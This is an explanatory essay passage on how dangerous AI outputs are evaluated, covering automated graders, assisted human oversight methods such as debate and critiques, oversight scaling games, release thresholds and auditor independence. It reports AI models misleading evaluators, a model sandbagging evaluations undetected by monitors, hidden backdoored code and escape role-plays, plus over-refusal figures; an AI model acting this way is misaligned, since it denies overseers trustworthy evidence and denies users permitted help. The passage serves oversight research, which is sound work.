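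Consistency is a more doubtful benefit. When a tired human reviewer misses a hazard, a colleague may catch it, but an AI grader that fails to recognize one kind of hazard will miss it in every test, and its results will look stable despite the error. An attacker who discovers this weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

How much a grader helps depends on its error rates and on how rare dangerous outputs are. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are dangerous and reviewers have time to read 1,000 chosen at random, they will see one dangerous output on average. In *Know Thy Judge*, HarmBench's classifier had a false negative rate of 12% and a false positive rate of 22% on the original answers. A grader with those error rates would flag 88 of the dangerous outputs and about 22,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the flagged outputs at random would see about four dangerous ones.

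If the developer could reduce the false-positive rate to 1% without missing any more hazards, the grader would flag about 1,090 outputs. The reviewers could read nearly all of these and would see about 80 of the dangerous ones. The 12 dangerous outputs that the grader missed would be among the roughly 98,900 it passed. Reviewers would have to read more than 5,000 of those to have an even chance of seeing at least one of the 12.

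## Helping people judge outputs beyond their own knowledge

AI models can also help people judge outputs instead of grading the outputs themselves. A model might list possible faults in an answer, argue for and against it, or break it into claims small enough to look up. To test whether such *assisted evaluation* works, researchers need people who can't judge the answers unaided and an independent way of knowing which answers are right.

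### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* is an experimental design that meets both needs. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first attempt at it. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with help from the model but not from the experts, who only check the results at the end. The non-experts are in much the same position as someone evaluating a model that knows more than they do, because they have a capable assistant but can't be sure when it is right.

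Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, simplified the design by using published answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an Anthropic model while they answered 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story.

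| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. But these results come from only four people per task. The researchers had hired five for each and left out one who did far better than the others unaided (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) and so didn't fit the design's definition of a non-expert. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked, whereas an evaluator who passes a dangerous output may never learn of the mistake.

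The model's help raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

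*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software instead of exam questions. People direct a model to write software they could not reliably check themselves, and experts evaluate the result.

### Critiques

A critique describes a specific fault in an answer. People may find it easier to confirm such a fault than to find it themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by asking people to list every fault they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques of each summary from a model, which they could adopt or edit.

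The researchers paid other workers to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, so that they knew what evaluators should find. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time. Critiques raised this to 45%, a large improvement, but people who had them still missed more than half of the flaws.

Assisted people also reported more faults that weren't real. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted people's critiques valid, and 73% of unassisted people's. Because assisted people wrote more critiques, the average number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

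Most of the assisted group's critiques came directly from the model. Across all the summaries, assisted people submitted about 50% more critiques than people working alone. They took about as many from the model as people working alone found in total, so they came up with only about half as many of their own. Some of the critiques they would otherwise have written were probably already among the model's, but an evaluator who mainly works through a list is less likely to notice a hazard that isn't on it.

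Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to critique their own summaries improved even faster. Models could tell good answers from bad ones better than they could explain what was wrong, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. So if an assistant points out no flaws in an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

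### Invented faults

OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to find errors in computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded each one (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique the contractors ranked highly.

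The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results first to the brevity of their reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Much of a critic's benefit may therefore come from thoroughness, which even experts can lack.

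CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems far more often than the contractors did. A critic that makes more claims is more likely both to catch a real bug and to report a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, and the edited critiques contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own.

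This kind of filtering requires an evaluator who can recognise an invented fault. An evaluator without the relevant knowledge may rate a set of weapon instructions as harmless if a critic wrongly claims they contain an error that would make them fail, or may raise a false alarm if the critic invents a hazard in an ordinary chemistry answer.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another reviewer examined the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the assisted reviewers saw only answers in which the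 critic had reported a problem. Even so, the result suggests that critics could help choose which outputs to check again after a human has approved them.

### Debate

An evaluator who can't tell whether a critique is right could ask for a reply to it. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

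Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debates between AI models help people answer questions about science-fiction stories they cannot read. The debaters could read the story, and each wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A tool marked any quotation that matched the story exactly. Human judges then chose between two answers. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

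AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more, but they were less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The single-adviser result fits the finding that models trained for human approval misled evaluators more often. The debate result suggests that adding an opponent can make some of that persuasive skill improve judges' accuracy.

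However, the judges in this experiment could understand the story and lacked only its text, so verified quotations could supply what they needed. A layperson judging a virology protocol may see all the relevant quotations and still not understand what they imply.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks to test whether debate helps judges who are less able, as well as less informed, than the debaters. Weaker AI models stood in for human judges. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. They also did clearly better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see. On tasks where nobody had hidden information, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering directly.

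Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a model normally would. A single adviser convinced the judge about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often but also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

### Debate with human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, without hiding a text from them. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In each experiment, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

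Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92) among people who judged the same pair of statements before and after reading a debate. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51% to 49%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than guessing, since its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group. With groups this small, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

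Voting produced better results, with the majority in a group right 62.5% of the time after the debates, up from 43% before them. Giving more weight to more confident people's votes raised the figure to 65.3%. This fits how majority voting works, since it tends to magnify whichever way individuals lean, and the debates moved individual accuracy from slightly below half to above it. Group discussion afterwards brought no further gain.

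People's more confident judgements were also more accurate. When the researchers kept only judgements made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from about 61% to 75%, but this left just over a quarter of them. A developer could use confidence to decide which judgements need another opinion, though one in four of the confident ones would still be wrong.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

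People who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts, an approach known as *decomposition*. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study came up with a version of it themselves. They asked the model whether each of four options was true, rather than which one was right, and cleared the conversation between questions. They could then use inconsistent replies to see where the model was unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's rubric for virology protocols similarly breaks a question about feasibility into questions about individual components.

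Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built decomposition into an assistant for checking facts at Google DeepMind. Given a sentence from an answer by the company's Gemini model, the assistant

1. splits the sentence into separate factual claims,
2. searches the web for evidence on each claim,
3. selects quotations from what it finds,
4. explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and
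5. gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence.

The researchers tested it on 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

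The researchers then gave people different parts of the assistant's work on the uncertain sentences. People's accuracy improved significantly only when they were shown just the search results and quotations.

| Accuracy on uncertain sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| People shown search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

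Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the same concern about evaluators who believe an AI system knows more than they do, because they are more likely to defer to it inappropriately. Developers can reduce the danger by showing evaluators the evidence and withholding the conclusion.

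Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes from people who saw the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice, since many of the same people had done the task before. In the experiments that ran at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences only from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, people had become much better at the task unaided. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

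The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the version that worked best used the separate claims to guide the search but didn't show people the list. Decomposition can also fail if the assistant omits a claim, which Jain and colleagues warned their raters could happen. A more basic problem for judging risk is that the danger may come from the combination, as in the romance scam, where each answer looked harmless on its own.

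### Whether assisted people beat the AI alone

Assisted people usually do better than unassisted people, but they don't always do better than an AI model working alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (2022) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed reading (2022) | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Stories, after debate (2024) | 60% | About 92%, with the story | 88%, without the story |
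| Fact-checking (2025) | 75% | 88% | 91%, with the AI deciding most cases |
| Scientific developments, after debate (2026) | 41% | 85% to 93% | 58% |

The comparisons in the last three rows are uneven. In the 2024 experiment, the AI could read the story and the human judges couldn't. In the fact-checking study, people decided only about 15% of the cases. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers ensured that about half the people started with a false belief. The AI scores come from five commercial models that had no such belief and had not yet read a debate. Still, the models scored 85% to 93%, far above what people scored after a debate.

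The two clear successes for individual people working with a model date from 2022, when the models were wrong about a third of the time. As models improve, an evaluator has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a right answer. The fact-checking result suggests that people can still contribute if they concentrate on cases where the AI is unreliable, but someone has to identify those cases. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to identify them. By their figures, about 125 of its errors were in sentences where it was confident, so no person reviewed them. Even perfect human judgement on the other 280 sentences, where it was less confident, would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93%.

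### What happens as the gap grows

An assistance method that works with today's models might fail with more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. Each has an *Elo rating*, the kind of score that chess players use, and

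P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

where *G* is the overseer's rating at the game and *H* is the other model's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues model how skill at a particular game depends on general capability. A model's game rating is flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line until it has mastered the game, where the rating levels off. The overseer and its opponent have separate lines. If the overseer's line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

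Engels and colleagues measured these lines by having AI models play four games. Overseers can also work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The researchers estimated the chance that oversight succeeds, with such chains allowed, against a model 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from capability | Estimated success |
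|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after a debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. That is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time in a debate. In the other three games, random play almost never wins.

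An invented example shows why a chain can help. Suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable model, but the target model is 1,000 points more capable, with each point of general capability worth one point in the game. The overseer is then 200 points behind and has a 24% chance of winning. If it first oversees a model halfway between, and that model oversees the target, the overseer at each step is 300 points ahead and has an 85% chance. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.85² ≈ 72%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the intermediate model becomes trustworthy once the first step succeeds. Adding steps doesn't help if the overseer is at a disadvantage against an equally capable model.

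All the players were AI models, so we can't use these figures to predict how human evaluators would do. People's general capability also stays roughly fixed while models improve, so a person at the start of the chain can't benefit from a steep overseer's line without better tools. The Backdoor Code results are more encouraging. More capable models won more often because their hidden malicious code was more likely to work, but when it did work, overseers found it no harder to detect than code from weaker models. However, the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues think the malicious code would often be obvious to a human.

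### From known answers to risk

Most of these experiments had answer keys, and the debate studies gave judges two options, one of them correct. Risk judgements often have no answer key, and the right answer may be a matter of degree, such as "moderately dangerous in the hands of a trained chemist". Debate can help a judge decide whether a protocol omits an essential step. It is less clear what would count as winning a debate about how many people could use the protocol or how bad the result would be.

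Sandwiching also requires someone who knows more than the model, and in fields such as virology, specialists often no longer do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more general problem in which people most need assistance with the tasks they struggle to evaluate, which makes it hard to verify that the assistance worked.

Dangerous outputs are also much rarer than the wrong answers in these tests are, so false alarms could outnumber correct flags, as they can with automated graders. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were dangerous, and judges correctly classified about 88% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones (the accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates), only 7% of their flags would be correct.

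Jain and colleagues come closest to testing a safety judgement. They describe false statements by deployed models as a safety problem, and the sentences they tested came from realistic use rather than an exam. But their raters judged only accuracy, which is one part of risk, and the most dangerous sentence in an answer can be accurate. Carro and colleagues included statements about whether scientists have safety concerns over "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The judges assessed a claim about a risk, but not whether a model's output would help someone create one.

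Researchers could run a more direct experiment where they can establish the outcome without relying on anyone's opinion. They could give evaluators who are not virologists protocols for harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, including some protocols that had worked in the laboratory and some that had failed. Some evaluators would work alone, while others would have critiques, a debate or a set of quotations, and an AI model would judge the same protocols by itself. In cybersecurity, researchers could do the same with programs they had already tested against a target. Such an experiment would measure how much each kind of help raises the recognition rate and how many false alarms come with it. Researchers would still need to check evaluators' estimates of uplift and severity separately.

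## How uncertain judgements become release decisions

An experiment like that could take months, but a developer with a finished model must decide much sooner whether to release it and with what protections. The large developers have written policies for these decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy define *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators supply evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, and the company then decides.

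### Three possible findings

| Finding | Evidence behind it | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed the threshold | Evaluators have seen it do what the threshold describes | Stronger safeguards |
| The model has not crossed it | Tests that would very probably have revealed the ability found no sign of it | Existing safeguards stay in place |
| The company cannot rule out that it has | Results are mixed or close, or the tests are too weak to settle the matter | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution |

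A company that says it cannot rule out a capability is admitting that its evidence is too weak to show that the model is safe, not reporting that it has found the model to be dangerous.

How a company acts when it admits it is unsure about a model's risk affects its incentive to evaluate the model well. A company that adds safeguards whenever it is unsure has a reason to pay for better evaluations, because weak ones lead to restrictions that may be unnecessary. But if it adds safeguards only after proof of danger, it will have to impose fewer restrictions when it learns less.

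### OpenAI's precaution in biology

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology as a precaution. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The domain experts who scored uplift on a "helpful-only" model contributed to the assessment. OpenAI asked them where the model gave detailed help with particular steps and where it gave only general summaries.

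OpenAI was still using the word "precautionarily" 14 months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help with laboratory work. OpenAI based the pass marks on experts' results, setting most of them at the score that only the best fifth of the experts reached. It also calculated a cautious score for the model by counting every refusal as a right answer, since a model may refuse to reveal something it knows.

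| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The third result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra's two scores on the 60 questions differ by the equivalent of 16 refusals. It got about 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. It would probably have passed if it had answered everything, unless the questions it refused were harder. OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may be *saturated*, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and may retire both.

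Even the test that Astra failed provides little reassurance. It has only 108 questions, so the 95% interval for a score of 45% is roughly 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from only 19 scientists.

OpenAI was more confident that Astra fell short of Critical in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work without people. Astra scored below the threshold on four tests that asked it to predict laboratory results. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package genetic material, with a correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor had done just as well on that test.

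For the other three tests, OpenAI based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says they were hard to set. The experts judged in advance how accurate a model's predictions would have to be to be worrying. A computer can then score the predictions against real measurements, so nobody has to recognise danger in a persuasive answer. But choosing the threshold still takes difficult judgement, and no experiment has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60 and not at 0.40.

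Experts also reviewed some outputs directly. Astra's helpful-only version was the first model to receive full marks for a response on a test of evading biosecurity screening run by SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested Astra before release. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the response's efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether it would work in practice.

### Astra's designation as Critical in cybersecurity

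In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in under four weeks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described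 the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component, but this result was less impressive than it looked. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about many of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

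OpenAI's own security experts then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. An automatic check would have recorded the first attack as a success without showing that the target was weaker than the real product, just as the matching hash in Zero Energy could not show that the router was faulty.

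The evidence still left some doubt about whether Astra met the definition. The first condition refers to "many" targets, and a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular, a company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

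### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company also released that model with its "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would provide the kind of weapons uplift that calls for them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities but has judged that they do not cross CB-2.

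The second judgement has become harder. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its conclusion on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", in a passage reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. OpenAI had applied the stricter label to Astra in a similar position, but Anthropic kept the less strict one, although the version for general use had extra safeguards in biology.

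*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the evidence for that model's successor, released on 1 September 2026. The reviewers agree that it probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they are less happy with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a realistic sense of its own reliability. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

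Three people are too few to represent a field. Even if all three had found the model unhelpful, up to 63% of similar experts might disagree, at 95% confidence, because

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

With 14 experts in full agreement, the corresponding figure is 19%.

The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic underestimated the model in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that scientists are paid $150 to $250 an hour, which would put the cost of each human attempt at $300 to $750. The reviewers want Anthropic to give the model more computing time, or to show that more time would not raise its score.

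Anthropic has also changed the threshold, which used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it is a weakening, because a state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists and a model that helped them past other obstacles. On the wording alone, he seems right that the new threshold is harder to cross. It may also be harder to judge, since evaluators now have to compare a model's work with that of the world's best specialists, few of whom are available to evaluate it.

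### The cost of caution and the cost of proof

A company can justify precautions without believing that its model is probably dangerous. They are worth taking if

probability of danger × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm costing 1,000 times as much as safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Evaluators can rarely establish that the probability is that low, so a company that follows this reasoning will use safeguards for most of its capable models.

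Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. In OpenAI's biology tests, unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The effect is much larger in cybersecurity, where defenders often need to build a trial attack to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

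Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may also slow or stop work unrelated to hacking, especially long tasks. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but when a program uses the model directly, the task stops.

Another problem is that a label no longer distinguishes between models when every new model receives it. Anthropic treated both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The label indicates which protections to use, but not which of the two models would help an attacker more. Saturated tests can't distinguish between models either. Writing about an earlier release in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argues that if a model passes every test for a capability, the company should either presume the capability or admit that it needed better tests. He accuses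 Anthropic of falling back on impressions. Expert impressions are still evidence, but outsiders can't easily check them, and a company under pressure to release a model may interpret them generously.

Waiting for proof before adding safeguards is also risky. OpenAI says that further laboratory uplift studies may show that Astra did not belong at High. The one large trial of novices tested models that were out of date by the time its results appeared. A company that insisted on such a trial before adding safeguards would release new models without them in the meantime. Attackers would keep any help they got from those models, whereas the company could remove an unnecessary filter later.

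### Who does the judging

There are few qualified evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do such evaluations. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who used to work on nuclear plants, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against such connections could therefore exclude many of the people best able to recognise a dangerous output.

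Some of the knowledge evaluators need is secret. OpenAI tests its biology safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and has shown them only to selected outsiders because publishing them could help attackers. Governments may also hold classified weapons information that private experts cannot see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Secrecy is reasonable here, but it means the public cannot tell whether a company chose the right scenarios.

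Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. A team with so little notice can run tests it already has, but will struggle to recruit a specialist to assess an unexpected finding.

Companies also pay many of their evaluators and control what they may publish. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Its contracts require assessors to submit publications for approval and to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. An evaluator who disagreed with OpenAI about an output might therefore be unable to show it to anyone else.

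Evaluators also have a reason to hold back criticism even if a company never asks them to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares the arrangement to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

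METR takes no money from AI companies but still has ties to them. It has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms, and that some staff have close personal relationships with people who work at the companies. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access like that of employees inside Anthropic, while another part of the firm helps to sell Anthropic's products to businesses. These evaluators should see far more than an outsider given a few days, but readers have more reason to doubt a favourable verdict from them.

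*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that inspectors check an evaluation by giving a second auditor the same access as the first and having them repeat the work. According to the reviewers, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1, though it gave outside organisations access to assess other risks, such as autonomy. The reviewers consider this highly concerning because the judgement depended so much on a few experts' opinions.

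### What the law asks of evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, NPR reported that no law required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it. In September, six leading companies voluntarily promised at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who supervise AI systems in use can "correctly interpret" the systems' output. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the article sets no standard of accuracy and no method of checking. A supervisor might satisfy the rule by reading an explanation of the output, without knowing whether the explanation is true.

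California has gone further in regulating evaluators. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of them. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit. Until someone defines an adequate audit, a company can use the registry to check whom it may hire, but not to determine how many virologists a biology evaluation needs or how much time they should have.

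Stricter rules could also encourage evaluators to do less. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan instead worries that without strong requirements, companies will test models for show. Both problems are plausible, and a rule that specified the expertise and time an assessment needs would make both less likely.

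### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that better evaluators would not be enough, because laws ask for assurances that nobody can obtain by looking at outputs. They rank the access an evaluator can have on five levels:

1. observing the model's behaviour
2. reading the developer's documents as well
3. partial access to the model's internal workings
4. full access to them
5. access from within a state body

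The *audit gap* is the difference between the level of access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the level independent evaluators can normally get. Seth and Sankarapu assessed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary policies. They think better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. They see a wider gap for SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks, because it depends on access that evaluators do not yet have on any scale.

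Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that behavioural tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability or an aim. A model that hides one during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so evaluators cannot use that record to tell the two apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many narrower claims, including that a capability is present.

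Recent evidence gives this argument some support. OpenAI found that when Astra was instructed to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed unprompted in the biology tests, but monitoring would not reliably have revealed it if it had. That weakens any finding that a model falls below a threshold.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators also examine models internally. Evaluators might train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators would also switch off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after safety training.

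Seth and Sankarapu respond to several objections. One is that aviation and medicine manage with behavioural tests and careful safety arguments. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate, whereas AI has no comparable limits yet. They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be just as fragile, since a probe may give consistent results without measuring what matters. In response, they would require all three methods to agree and, if a trial of the approach fails, have governments demand more modest claims from developers.

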